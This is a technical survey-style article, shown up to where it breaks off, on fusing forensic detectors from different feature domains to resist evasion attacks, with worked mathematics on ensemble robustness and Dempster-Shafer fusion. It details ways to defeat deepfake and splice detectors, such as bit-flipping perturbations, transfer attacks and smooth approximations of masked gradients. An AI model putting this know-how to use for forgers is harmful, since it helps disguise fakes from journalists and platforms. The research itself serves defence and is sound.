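# Combining forensic detectors from different feature domains to resist evasion attacks

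## Forensic detectors, feature domains and evasion attacks

Media forensics aims to establish whether an image, video or sound recording is genuine, edited or machine-made. Its main tool is the forensic detector, a program that scores a media file for signs of manipulation or synthetic origin. Such programs are useful to journalists, police and social media platforms. In an evasion attack, a forger makes small, calculated changes to the file, usually too faint to see, so that the detector gives the wrong verdict. Evasion attacks are a branch of counter-forensics, which covers any technique for hiding or forging the traces that forensic detectors use. One proposed defence is to combine the scores of several detectors that rely on different kinds of evidence, so that the forger has to mislead all of them with one set of changes.

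*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector of AI-generated images as a function that maps an image to a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a machine made it. The detector flags the image if the number reaches a fixed threshold, often 0.5. Most detectors share this outward form. Accuracy depends on the threshold, so researchers usually report the AUROC (some papers write AUC), the probability that the detector scores a random fake above a random genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the detector almost always scores fakes as more genuine than real photographs.

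### Four feature domains

A feature domain is the representation in which a detector searches for traces. The most direct is the pixel grid. The survey *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020) describes a trace that most digital cameras leave there. Each element of the sensor records only red, green or blue, and the camera fills in the other two colours from neighbouring elements, a step called demosaicing. The filled-in values therefore correlate with their neighbours in a pattern that repeats across the picture. If a forger pastes in a region from a photograph taken with another camera model, the pattern in that region doesn't match the rest. For machine-made images, researchers more often train a neural network directly on pixels to separate real from fake, without specifying which traces it should use.

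Other detectors work on discrete cosine transform (DCT) coefficients. The DCT rewrites a block of pixels as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies, and each coefficient gives the strength of one wave. JPEG compression applies the DCT to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. When someone edits a JPEG and saves it again with a different step size, the old coefficients are already close to multiples of the first step, and the second rounding sorts them into bins of another width. With a first step of 2 and a second of 3, every odd bin collects two of the old values and every even bin only one, so a histogram of the coefficients shows periodic peaks and valleys. Forensic researchers were using this pattern by 2009 to find forgeries block by block, according to the review of earlier work in *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image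 Manipulation Detection and Localization* (2021). A pasted region can be detected because it lacks the double-compression pattern of its surroundings.

Synthetic images leave a different trace in the same domain. Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, averaged the DCT spectra of 10,000 images at a time and found a grid-like pattern in the output of generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading image generators. They suspected that the cause was upsampling, the repeated enlargement that turns a GAN's short input list of numbers into a full picture. To test this, they trained three versions of one generator that differed only in upsampling method, and the smoother methods produced weaker artefacts. The pattern was so regular that a simple linear classifier could separate real from generated faces in DCT space.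 The same kind of classifier reached only about 76% accuracy on raw pixels.

Noise residuals come from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) defines a residual as the difference between a pixel's value and the value predicted from its neighbours. Taking this difference removes most of the visible content, which reveals little about tampering and masks its weak statistical traces. A typical filter, used in *Autoencoder with recurrent neural networks for video forgery detection* (2017), multiplies four adjacent pixels by 1, −3, 3 and −1 and adds the results. The sum is close to zero where brightness changes smoothly. The detector then rounds the residuals to five levels and counts how often each combination of four neighbouring values occurs. These counts, called co-occurrences,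 cover 625 possible combinations, or 338 after symmetric ones are merged. They shift when an edit smooths or resamples part of a picture. The "rich model", a well-known feature set from steganalysis, combines many such filters and has 34,671 features.

The last domain consists of the internal features of large pretrained networks. The usual choice is CLIP, which learned to match pictures with descriptions from 400 million pairs of images and captions. In *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2023) left CLIP unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on the list of numbers it computes for each image. The cues such a classifier uses are harder to name than a peak in a histogram. In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) compared detector scores with written descriptions of photographic qualities. Clean,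 carefully composed, technically polished pictures tended to get higher synthetic scores than pictures taken in messy conditions, but the associations were spread over many overlapping cues and changed with the training data.

### How an evasion attack works

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to make a loss small, where the loss measures how far the output lies from the right answer. An attacker turns this around, holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the image to make the loss large:

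$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here x is the original image, y its true label (for example, fake), f the detector, L the loss and δ the change the attacker adds. The condition under the maximum is the perturbation budget. With the L-infinity norm and ε = 8/255, no colour value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The L2 norm instead limits the overall size of the change, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest stay the same.

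The gradient of the loss shows whether slightly raising or lowering each colour value in the image would increase the loss. The attacker moves all the values slightly in the direction that increases it, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats the process with a newly computed gradient. Each change is tiny, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and the effects of the changes on the score add up.

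The method also works against detectors that compute features from the pixels. DCT coefficients and filter residuals are weighted sums of pixel values, so an attacker can compute the gradient through them back to the image. Rounding and counting, as in co-occurrence matrices, interfere with this because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value. An attacker then needs a smooth approximation of those features or a search that doesn't use gradients.

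All this assumes a white-box attacker, who has the detector. Barni, Stamm and Tondi (2018), in *Adversarial Multimedia Forensics*, call this "perfect knowledge", a term from research on adversarial machine learning. A black-box attacker lacks the detector's internals and has two main options. The first is a query-based attack, in which the attacker sends altered files to the detector and estimates from its outputs which changes help. This takes many queries. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, found it one of the least effective of the five attacks they tried, even with up to 500 queries. The second is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the change on a substitute detector, or surrogate, and hopes that it also works on the target.

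Laundering, the crudest method, requires neither a detector nor a calculated perturbation. The attacker recompresses, resizes, blurs or otherwise filters a file in the hope that the traces disappear. When Mavali and colleagues combined blur, shrinking to half size, heavy JPEG compression and added noise, the average AUROC of four detectors fell from 0.875 to 0.666. The effect varies greatly with the feature domain. When Cozzolino and colleagues shrank images from three versions of Stable Diffusion to a quarter of their size, a detector that relied on low-level traces dropped from a perfect AUROC to between 0.42 and 0.46, while the best of their CLIP-based detectors stayed above 0.9.

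### One detector is not enough

The classic demonstration is *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020). Its main target was a detector by Wang and colleagues, a standard image-recognition network (ResNet-50) trained on about 720,000 images, half of them real and half generated by ProGAN. The detector recognised images from ten other generators not used in its training, withstood blurring and JPEG compression, and had an AUROC of 0.95. With white-box access, Carlini and Farid reduced the AUROC to 0.0005 by flipping the lowest-order bit of pixel values, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. Flipping bits in 1% of the pixels was enough to make the detector classify half of the fakes as real, and flipping them in under 11% was enough for nearly all.

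For the black-box test, they trained their own surrogate, a smaller network with a simpler training procedure and a mediocre AUROC of 0.85. They computed perturbations against it and ran the original target on the same altered images. The target's AUROC fell to 0.22, well below chance, so an attacker does not need a good copy of the detector. However, both networks were of the ResNet type, took pixels as input and were trained on ProGAN images, so the experiment does not show how well such a perturbation would transfer to a detector in another domain.

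Carlini and Farid also attacked the frequency-based detector of Frank and colleagues, this time with white-box access. Flipping the lowest-order bit of half the pixels cut the share of ProGAN images it detected from 99% to 0%. Moving a single detector to another domain therefore gives no protection against an attacker who has its gradients. Forensic detectors are probably vulnerable partly because the traces they rely on are faint. Reducing the detector of Wang and colleagues to chance took a perturbation about one sixteenth as large as an ordinary object classifier of the same design requires.

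Single detectors were still this weak in tests from 2025 and 2026. In the RAID study, white-box attacks lowered the AUROC of all seven detectors to 0.05 or less. Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026), in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, ran three white-box attacks on 20 pairings of detector and image generator, and the detectors still caught, on average, between 0.35% and 1.56% of the fakes.

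Detectors that don't use a trained classifier are also vulnerable to evasion. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) tested three detectors that pass an image through part of an image generator and flag it if it comes back almost unchanged. On a small sample of 300 synthetic and 100 real images, all three did no better than chance at perturbation budgets of 3/255 or 4/255.

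Detectors are also vulnerable when attackers cannot see their internals. In the current version of their study, Mavali and colleagues used transfer attacks to reduce the average AUROC of four detectors from 0.875 to roughly zero. They computed each attack on the other three detectors, at least one of which had an architecture broadly similar to the target's. The commercial detector HIVE, whose internals they did not have, fell from 0.989 to 0.766 on a sample of 200 images. A single detector can be hardened to some extent. When they swapped in a version of CLIP trained to resist perturbations, AUROC under their strongest attack rose from about zero to 0.757, but AUROC on untouched images fell from 0.914 to 0.844.

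### Rules for combining detectors

Fusion turns the scores or decisions of several detectors into one verdict. Four rules recur in the literature:

- **Average score:** take the mean of the scores and compare it with a threshold.
- **Majority vote:** let each detector decide for itself and follow the larger camp.
- **At-least-one rule:** flag the file if any detector flags it. With a common threshold, this amounts to using the highest score.
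- **Trained combiner:** feed the scores into a further classifier that has learned from labelled examples how much weight each deserves.

The choice of combination rule matters a great deal under attack. Suppose three detectors give a fake scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, with a threshold of 0.5, and the attacker lowers only the first score, to 0.1. The average falls to 0.43 and the fake passes, even though two detectors still flag it. A majority vote still catches the fake until the attacker pushes a second score below the threshold. Under the at-least-one rule, the attacker must push all three below it. A trained combiner can behave like any of these rules, depending on its training data, and an attacker with white-box access can include it in the gradient calculation along with the detectors.

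Cozzolino and colleagues applied the at-least-one rule in a test with no attacker. They paired their CLIP-based detector with the low-level detector from the shrinking test and labeled an image real only if both detectors did. Across 18 generators, the average AUROC rose from 0.894 for the CLIP detector alone to 0.930, and accuracy rose from 73.1% to 80.5%. On compressed and resized images, where the low-level traces were degraded, the gain was only about one percentage point on each measure.

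Barni and colleagues list the fusion of tools that look for different traces among the designs that should be harder to attack, even for an attacker with perfect knowledge. Testing this requires an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence and targets the whole fused system. This follows Carlini and Farid's principle that a defence is only interesting if it holds against an adversary who is aware of it.

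The at-least-one rule also raises more false alarms on genuine files. If three detectors each raise a false alarm on 5% of them, and do so independently, the combination raises one on about 14%. An attacker may also want to make a real photograph look fake in order to discredit it. Carlini and Farid found this harder than hiding a fake, since making half of the real images look fake took flips in just under 7% of the pixels. But under the at-least-one rule, the attacker has to mislead only the weakest detector.

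## Why detectors in different domains could be harder to fool together

Suppose three detectors all flag the same fake. Each divides the space of possible images into a region it scores as fake and a region it scores as genuine. Under the at-least-one rule, the attacker has to move the image to a point that lies in all three genuine regions. That point can't be closer to the original than the nearest point that fools the hardest of the three detectors, so adding a detector never reduces the change needed to hide a fake, as long as the other detectors' thresholds stay the same. Whether it makes the necessary change much larger depends on where the genuine regions lie. If one small change moves the image into all three, the second and third detectors add no protection.

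Detectors that use different traces should be harder to fool together because hiding each trace should require different changes to the image. Hiding a GAN's grid pattern takes changes at particular frequencies. Hiding the missing double compression of a pasted region takes changes that shift DCT coefficients into particular histogram bins, and there is no obvious reason why one repair should help with the other. Barni and colleagues include this kind of fusion among designs they call "intrinsically more secure", along with larger feature sets and secret, random choices of features. They contrast these designs with the more common practice of studying a known attack and building a detector that exposes its traces. An attacker who expects the new detector can adapt to it, and this cycle can continue indefinitely. Fusion is not tied to one attack, but Barni and colleagues don't calculate how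 much security it adds.

### What a second detector costs the attacker

For small changes, a detector's score is roughly a weighted sum of the pixel values, so we can easily calculate how large a change is needed to fool one or more detectors. Let the unit vector $u_i$ be the direction in which the fake score of detector i falls fastest, and suppose every score has to fall by 1. Fooling one detector then takes a change of L2 size 1. Fooling n detectors takes a change δ with $u_i \cdot \delta \ge 1$ for every i.

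Suppose also that every pair of directions has the same correlation r, the cosine of the angle between them. Adding up the n conditions gives $(u_1 + \dots + u_n) \cdot \delta \ge n$. The sum of the directions has length $\sqrt{n(1+(n-1)r)}$, so δ must be at least n divided by that length:

$$\|\delta\|_2 \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}}$$

A step along the sum of the directions reaches this minimum exactly. Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues prove the same bound for image classifiers in *Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations*. Their version includes the required change in score and the length of the gradients as extra factors.

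For two detectors with gradients at right angles (r = 0), the attacker needs a change 1.41 times as large as for one. At r = 0.5 the factor is 1.15, and at r = −0.5 it is 2. The factor grows slowly as detectors are added: it is 2 for four detectors at right angles and 10 for a hundred. With a positive correlation, it stays below $1/\sqrt{r}$ however many detectors are added, so a hundred detectors at r = 0.5 require a slightly smaller change than two at right angles.

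The size of the edit needed to fool all n detectors grows without limit as the correlation r between their gradients approaches −1/(n−1), which for two detectors means exactly opposite gradients. But with opposite gradients, any edit that makes an image look more genuine to one detector makes it look more fake to the other, even if the edit has nothing to do with forgery. Yang and colleagues (2021) therefore aim for gradients at right angles in *TRS*, a method for training ensembles of image classifiers. They describe models with opposite gradients as contradictory rather than diverse.

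Dabouei and colleagues tested how much of the theoretical gain holds in real networks. They trained four classifiers together so that their gradients pointed in different directions and had similar lengths. On three standard sets of small images, the smallest L2 change that fooled the ensemble was 2.4 to 2.75 times as large as for its most robust member. This is somewhat more than the factor of 2 predicted for gradients at right angles, as expected from the slightly negative correlations they achieved. However, all four networks took pixels as input, and the separation came from training, whereas for forensic detectors in different domains it would have to come from the traces themselves.

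The equal margins in the example also make the defence look stronger than it would with unequal margins. If fooling two detectors separately takes perturbations of size $a$ and $b$, and their gradients are at right angles, fooling both takes a perturbation of size $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.2, adding the second detector raises the required size only from 1 to 1.02. This fits a remark in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) that ensembles of defences are usually not much stronger than their strongest part. The factor also multiplies a very small perturbation. Carlini and Farid defeated single detectors by changing pixel values by one level out of 255, and twice that change would still be invisible.

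### Other budgets and voting rules

An L-infinity budget limits each pixel's change separately, so the correlation between gradients no longer determines how large a change the attacker needs. For example, suppose two detectors on a four-pixel image have gradients (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and each score must move by 2. Changing the first two pixels by 1 fools the first detector, and changing the last two by 1 fools the second. The attacker can do both without changing any pixel by more than 1, so fooling both detectors requires no larger budget than fooling one.

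Now let the gradients be (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which are also at right angles. Changing all four pixels by 0.5 is enough to fool either detector alone. But changing either of the last two pixels moves the two scores in opposite directions, so only the first two can help against both detectors, and each has to change by 1, twice as much as before. Measured by the L2 norm, adding the second detector makes the required change 1.41 times as large in both examples.

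Detectors that examine separate parts of a picture resemble the first pair, whereas detectors that use separate frequencies resemble the second, because each cosine wave covers a whole block of pixels and attacks on the detectors must alter the same pixel values. Dabouei and colleagues note that no simple formula covers every norm, though numerical methods can find the answer for given gradients. *D4* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2022) derives, for both norms, a related bound on the number of independent directions that fool all detectors in an ensemble.

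A majority vote lets the attacker ignore the detectors that are hardest to fool. With three detectors at right angles, fooling two requires an L2 perturbation of 1.41, compared with 1.73 for all three.

Averaging detector scores also lets an attacker make up for one detector by fooling another by a wide margin. Suppose one detector's gradient is three times as long as the other's, so that fooling them separately takes perturbations of size 1/3 and 1. If the scores are unbounded, the attacker can push the first far enough past its threshold to bring the average below the threshold with a perturbation of size 0.63, less than it takes to fool the second detector alone. Confining scores between 0 and 1 limits this effect but does not rule it out. Dabouei and colleagues saw it when they left gradient lengths uncontrolled. Attacks on averaged ensembles of three and four networks changed the verdict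 while fooling only 37% and 34% of the members on average.

### A new domain does not hide the gradient

So far the attacker has known every detector's gradient. Moving a detector to the DCT domain does not prevent this, because the coefficients are weighted sums of pixel values. Write the transform as a matrix T and the classifier on the coefficients as h, so that the score of an image x is h(Tx). The chain rule then gives

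$$\nabla_x\, h(Tx) = T^{\top}\, \nabla_z h(z), \qquad z = Tx.$$

With the usual scaling, the transpose of the DCT matrix T is the inverse DCT. The attacker can therefore compute which coefficient changes would help and use the inverse DCT to convert them into pixel changes, as an image decoder does. The transform also preserves L2 length, so a change has the same L2 size in coefficients and pixels. Under an L-infinity budget, small pixel changes can add up to a large change in one coefficient. For example, raising all 64 pixels of a block by 1 raises its constant coefficient by 8.

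An invertible feature extractor is convenient for the attacker but not essential. Barni and colleagues point out that many white-box attacks changed the features directly, which makes it hard to control the damage to the picture and to find an image with the desired features. An attack that changes the pixels avoids both problems because it only has to compute features from an image.

Rounding, histograms and co-occurrence counts make the exact gradient zero almost everywhere, even though a small change to the image could still alter the verdict. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a defence has no useful gradients for the attacker to follow. Athalye and colleagues call gradients "shattered" when they are missing or wrong. They get around this by running the real detector forwards and using a smooth approximation of the step that blocks the gradient only when computing the gradient.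 Reducing the number of brightness levels or applying JPEG compression barely changes a picture, so for these steps the approximation can treat the output as equal to the input.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the six resembles the binning in a histogram, since it replaces each colour value with a series of yes-or-no values showing which thresholds it exceeds. Its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An attack that used a smooth approximation of the thresholds reduced accuracy to 0% under the same limit on changes to the image.

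Goebel and Manjunath (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Co-Occurrence Features for GAN Detection*, did the same to a forensic detector. The detector counted how often each pair of values occurred in horizontally adjacent pixels and passed the counts to a neural network. Goebel and Manjunath replaced the count with a smooth version that gives the same result for whole-number pixel values. With access to the network, and changing each pixel value by at most one level, they cut the share of GAN images it detected from 98% to 0%. A second attack, which used only the knowledge that the detector relied on co-occurrences, brought detection below 4%, though without a fixed limit on the pixel changes.

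### When the fusion rule masks the gradient

Masking can also come from the way an ensemble combines its members. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) studied an object classifier that takes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of one network. Under a standard set of attacks with a budget of 8/255, the classifier kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. These figures were too high partly because of the rule for combining the predictions. When Zhang and colleagues computed attacks on a version that took a plain average, the altered images also fooled the original. Together with averaging over the random noise and a longer search, this reduced accuracy to 11% and 14%. An evaluation can also understate robustness,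 as the first version of theirs did because a bug allowed changes larger than the budget.

The at-least-one rule can similarly make detectors look harder to fool together than they are. When the rule takes the highest score, the gradient comes only from the detector that currently gives that score. An attack that follows this gradient can lower one score while raising another, then reverse, and make little progress. Its failure therefore doesn't show how far away an image that fools all the detectors is. Gradient masking can occur even when the ensemble is fully differentiable, since *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in networks with no step like JPEG compression.

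According to Athalye and colleagues, gradient masking is likely if transfer or query attacks do better than white-box attacks, if random search finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss, or if attacks with no limit on perturbation size still fail to bring accuracy to zero.

### Do the gradients really point in different directions?

Goebel and Manjunath's experiments allow a rough check of the geometric argument. Besides the co-occurrence detector, they trained one on pixels and one on the Fourier spectrum, a frequency representation related to the DCT. All three use the same type of network. They attacked each detector with full access to it, changing no pixel value by more than one level, and then ran all three on the altered images. The table shows the share of GAN images that each detector still caught.

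| Detector's domain | No attack | Attack on co-occurrence detector | Attack on Fourier detector | Attack on pixel detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | 98.4% | 0.0% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| Fourier | 93.4% | 85.3% | 28.4% | 88.8% |
| Pixels | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

Attacks on a detector in one domain had little effect on detectors in the others, so an attacker who targets only one detector would usually fail against all three together. But none of the attacks targeted all three. If the detectors' gradients are nearly at right angles, fooling all three in the worked example takes 1.73 times the L2 distortion needed to fool one. That is a small increase for an attacker who has so far changed each pixel by only one level.

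A cruder attack also transferred much better between detectors. It made the high-frequency content of a fake resemble that of a real photograph, needed no access to any classifier, and was not limited to one-level changes. Detection fell to about 63% for co-occurrences, 24% to 31% for the Fourier spectrum and 29% to 38% for pixels. Presumably all three detectors rely to some extent on the same fine detail, even though their inputs represent it differently. The later RAID study measured how well attacks transfer between a wider range of detectors.

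### Diverse gradients are not enough

A gradient describes a detector only near the image at which the attacker computes it. Two gradients can be at right angles there and swing into line a short distance away. The borders of the genuine regions may even run close together while the gradients remain at right angles almost everywhere. Yang and colleagues therefore add a second condition, smoothness. A model is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. For an attacker who wants both of two models to give a particular wrong label, they prove that

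$$\Pr(\text{both fooled}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on unaltered images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model assigns to the wrong label before the attack, ε is the L2 budget, B is the greatest length of a gradient and S is the highest correlation between the two gradients anywhere. Lowering S from 1 to 0 reduces the expression in brackets only from 2 to 1.71. It does nothing to the last term, so if β is large the bound becomes useless however diverse the gradients are.

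In experiments by Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, diverse gradients alone did not protect an ensemble against a strong attack. They trained one ensemble only for diverse gradients and another for both diversity and smoothness. Under an iterative white-box attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 levels out of 255, accuracy was 0.0% for the first and 50.5% for the second. When the budget doubled, the second ensemble's accuracy fell to 15.1%. Under a weaker, single-step attack with a budget of 0.02, the first ensemble did better, with 56.1% against 44.2%, so testing only that attack would have led to the wrong conclusion about gradient diversity.

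Smoothness contributed slightly more than diversity in their tests, so some of the gain probably comes from making each individual model harder to fool, which doesn't require an ensemble.

Making each network in an ensemble more robust can also make attacks transfer more often between them. *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) limited the Lipschitz constant of three networks, which is how fast a model's output can change with its input. This differs from β-smoothness, which concerns how fast the gradient changes. Each network became more robust, but attacks on one transferred more often to the others, probably because the constraint leaves the networks less room to differ. Adding a training term that pushed corresponding layers to differ raised the accuracy of ensembles of these constrained networks under black-box attack on CIFAR-10 by 6 percentage points.

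These results come from object classifiers that all take pixels as input. Detectors in different domains may stay different after hardening because their inputs differ by design. But they have to respond to very faint traces, which is likely to give them steep gradients, so a small change to the input shifts their scores more.

### The price in false alarms

If n independent detectors each wrongly flag a share p of genuine files, the at-least-one rule wrongly flags a share of $1-(1-p)^n$. For three detectors at 5% each, that is about 14%. Suppose a platform checks 100,000 images, of which 1,000 are fake. One detector would flag 4,950 genuine images, and the three together about 14,100. Even if they caught every fake, 93% of the flagged images would be genuine. Dabouei and colleagues, writing about classifiers in general, consider it impractical to reject every input on which the members of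 an ensemble disagree.

Real detectors are seldom independent. Heavy compression may confuse several of them on the same photographs, and this overlap lowers the combined false-alarm rate. If three detectors each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate lies between 5% and 15%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

The analyst can bring the overall false-alarm rate back to 5% by raising the thresholds until each detector gives a false alarm on only 1.7% of genuine images. But this moves the border of each genuine region closer to the fakes, which makes evasion somewhat easier. Suppose that each detector's scores for genuine images follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. A fake scores 4 standard deviations above the genuine average on all three detectors, and their gradients are at right angles and equally long. The table compares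 the L2 size of the changes needed for evasion with the size needed to fool one detector at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Rule | False alarms at original threshold | Attacker's cost at original threshold | Attacker's cost at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| At least one of three | 14.3% | 1.73 | 1.38 |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| Average of three | 0.2% | 1.73 | 2.24 |

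At equal false-alarm rates, the at-least-one rule is the weakest of the three fusion rules here. Majority voting and averaging produce few false alarms, so the analyst can lower their thresholds and keep the fake further from the decision boundary.

The ranking of the rules changes if the fake leaves a trace in only one domain, as might happen when a forgery's only flaw is its JPEG history. Suppose one detector gives the fake a score of 4 and the other two give it 0, with all rules again set to 5% false alarms. The majority vote then misses the fake even without an attack. The average still catches it, but the attacker needs only 0.28 times the change that would fool the right detector alone. Under the at-least-one rule the figure is 0.80, so the attack is still slightly easier than it would be against the right detector alone, but to use only that detector, the analyst would have to know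 in advance which one it was.

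## Fusing JPEG forensic tools with evidence theory, 2013–2014

When a forger pastes part of one photograph into another, the resulting traces depend on the compression history of both. The analyst seldom knows that history, so can't tell in advance which tool to trust. In *A Framework for Decision Fusion in Image Forensics Based on Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Fontani, Bianchi and colleagues (2013) built a system for this situation that combines the scores of separate tools using what is known about each tool and about the traces. They avoided a combiner trained on forgeries because it would need examples of every possible combination of traces, and realistic forgeries take a long time to make.

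### Mass, doubt and conflict

A 50% probability of tampering could mean that half of all images like this one are forgeries, or that there is no useful evidence either way. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster introduced and Glenn Shafer developed, distinguishes these cases. For each source of evidence, it divides a total of 1 among "tampered", "genuine" and "don't know", and the amounts are called masses. If the odds are known to be even, "tampered" and "genuine" each get 0.5. If there is no evidence at all, "don't know" gets 1. The theory also doesn't need a prior probability of tampering, which an analyst could hardly estimate.

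Dempster's rule combines two independent sources. It multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other and assigns the product to whatever the two statements have in common. "Tampered" and "don't know" together give "tampered", since the second source doesn't contradict the first. "Tampered" and "genuine" have nothing in common, so their product counts as conflict. In symbols,

$$m_{12}(X) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{A\cap B = X} m_1(A)\,m_2(B), \qquad K=\sum_{A\cap B=\varnothing} m_1(A)\,m_2(B),$$

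where K is the total conflict. Dividing by 1 − K makes the remaining masses add up to 1 again.

Suppose two tools look for the same trace by different means. Tool A puts 0.6 on "tampered", 0.1 on "genuine" and 0.3 on "don't know", and tool B puts 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The nine products are:

| | B: tampered (0.5) | B: genuine (0.2) | B: don't know (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: tampered (0.6)** | tampered 0.30 | conflict 0.12 | tampered 0.18 |
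| **A: genuine (0.1)** | conflict 0.05 | genuine 0.02 | genuine 0.03 |
| **A: don't know (0.3)** | tampered 0.15 | genuine 0.06 | don't know 0.09 |

"Tampered" gets a mass of 0.63, "genuine" 0.11 and "don't know" 0.09, and the conflict is 0.17. Dividing the first three by 0.83 (1 − 0.17) gives fused masses of 0.76, 0.13 and 0.11. The two tools together support tampering more strongly than either does alone.

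If a forger alters the image so that tool B puts 0.8 on "genuine" and 0.2 on "don't know", the fused masses become 0.23 for "tampered" and 0.65 for "genuine". Tool B's error now outweighs tool A's output, which could not happen under the at-least-one rule. The conflict K rises from 0.17 to 0.48, which is a useful warning, but the division removes it from the result, so an analyst sees it only if the system records K separately.

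Independence matters because Dempster's rule counts repeated evidence twice. If two tools each assign 0.6 to "tampered" and 0.4 to "don't know", the fused mass on "tampered" is 0.84, even if both tools measured the same thing. Fontani and colleagues therefore advise dropping the less reliable of two tools that use the same model of the same trace.

### Five tools and three traces

They fused five tools that look for three traces of JPEG compression. Two look for the double compression described earlier, which the pasted region lacks. Another two look for misaligned compression, which occurs when a pasted region carries an old grid of 8 by 8 blocks that doesn't line up with the new one. The fifth looks for a "JPEG ghost" by recompressing the picture at several quality levels and checking whether the suspect region changes unusually little at one of them, a sign that the region was JPEG-compressed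 before.

These tools do not all react to the same forgeries. Fontani, Argones-Rúa and colleagues (2013), in *The Watchful Forensic Analyst*, list four ways of making a splice, which cover most combinations of traces:

| Pasted region | Host picture | Tools that can detect the splice |
|---|---|---|
| From a JPEG, off the block grid | Uncompressed | 2 (misaligned compression) |
| Uncompressed | JPEG | 3 (double compression, ghost) |
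| From a JPEG, on the block grid | Uncompressed | 1 (ghost) |
| From a JPEG, off the block grid | JPEG | All 5 |

A forger therefore has to fool fewer tools than the system contains. Someone who pastes a JPEG region into an uncompressed picture, aligned with the block grid, has to fool only the ghost tool.

Three simple curves convert each tool's score into masses. For example, if a tool almost always gives scores below 0.2 or above 0.6 in training, a score of 0.5 becomes mostly "don't know". The system then discounts the masses on "trace present" and "trace absent" by multiplying them by the tool's reliability R, a number between 0 and 1, and moves the rest to "don't know". Fontani and colleagues gave one of the double-compression tools a reliability of 0.4 and the ghost tool 0.85. For the other three, reliability varied with the quality setting of the last JPEG compression.

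In the example above, a reliability of 0.4 for the misled tool B would have reversed the outcome. Its mass on "genuine" would shrink from 0.8 to 0.32, and the fused result would be 0.50 for "tampered" against 0.24 for "genuine". Discounting thus limits how much an unreliable tool can shift the fused result toward "genuine" when the image is forged.

A tool's reliability also depends on the brightness and size of the region it examines. In tests on 50,400 images, Fontani and colleagues found that one double-compression tool had an AUROC of about 0.85 on regions of medium brightness but only 0.52, close to guessing, on nearly white ones. Its AUROC was about 0.69 on the smallest regions and 0.89 on the largest. A forger could exploit this by pasting a small, overexposed patch, without calculating any perturbation.

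### Which traces can occur together

Tools that look for different traces can't directly contradict each other, since one trace may be present and the other absent. The system first combines the evidence for each trace, then compares its belief that at least one trace is present with its belief that none is. If the evidence for two unrelated traces assigns masses a and b to "present", the belief in at least one is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). This is a graded version of the at-least-one rule. If tool A again assigns 0.6 to "present" and 0.1 to "absent", and the misled tool looks for another trace, the resulting belief is 0.6 for tampering and 0.08 for a genuine image.

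The last step rules out impossible combinations of traces. A splice that produces the double-compression trace also produces a ghost, although a ghost can occur without double compression. If a splice produces both a ghost and misaligned compression, the double-compression trace must be present too. These rules leave five of the eight combinations of three traces, including the one with no traces. The system treats any belief mass on the other three as conflict.

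This can help or hurt a forger. Suppose the double-compression evidence assigns 0.8 to "present" and 0.2 to "don't know", but the forger has caused the ghost tool to assign 0.7 to "absent" and 0.3 to "don't know". Without the compatibility rules, the belief in tampering is 0.8 and the belief in a genuine image is zero. With them, 0.56 of the mass becomes conflict, and after division the beliefs are 0.55 and 0.32. The rules make this half-hidden forgery look less suspicious, and only the high value of K indicates a problem. Fontani and colleagues suggest recording K because a very high value may mean that the image violates the assumptions of one or more tools, but their decision rule compares only the two beliefs.

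### Comparison with other fusion rules

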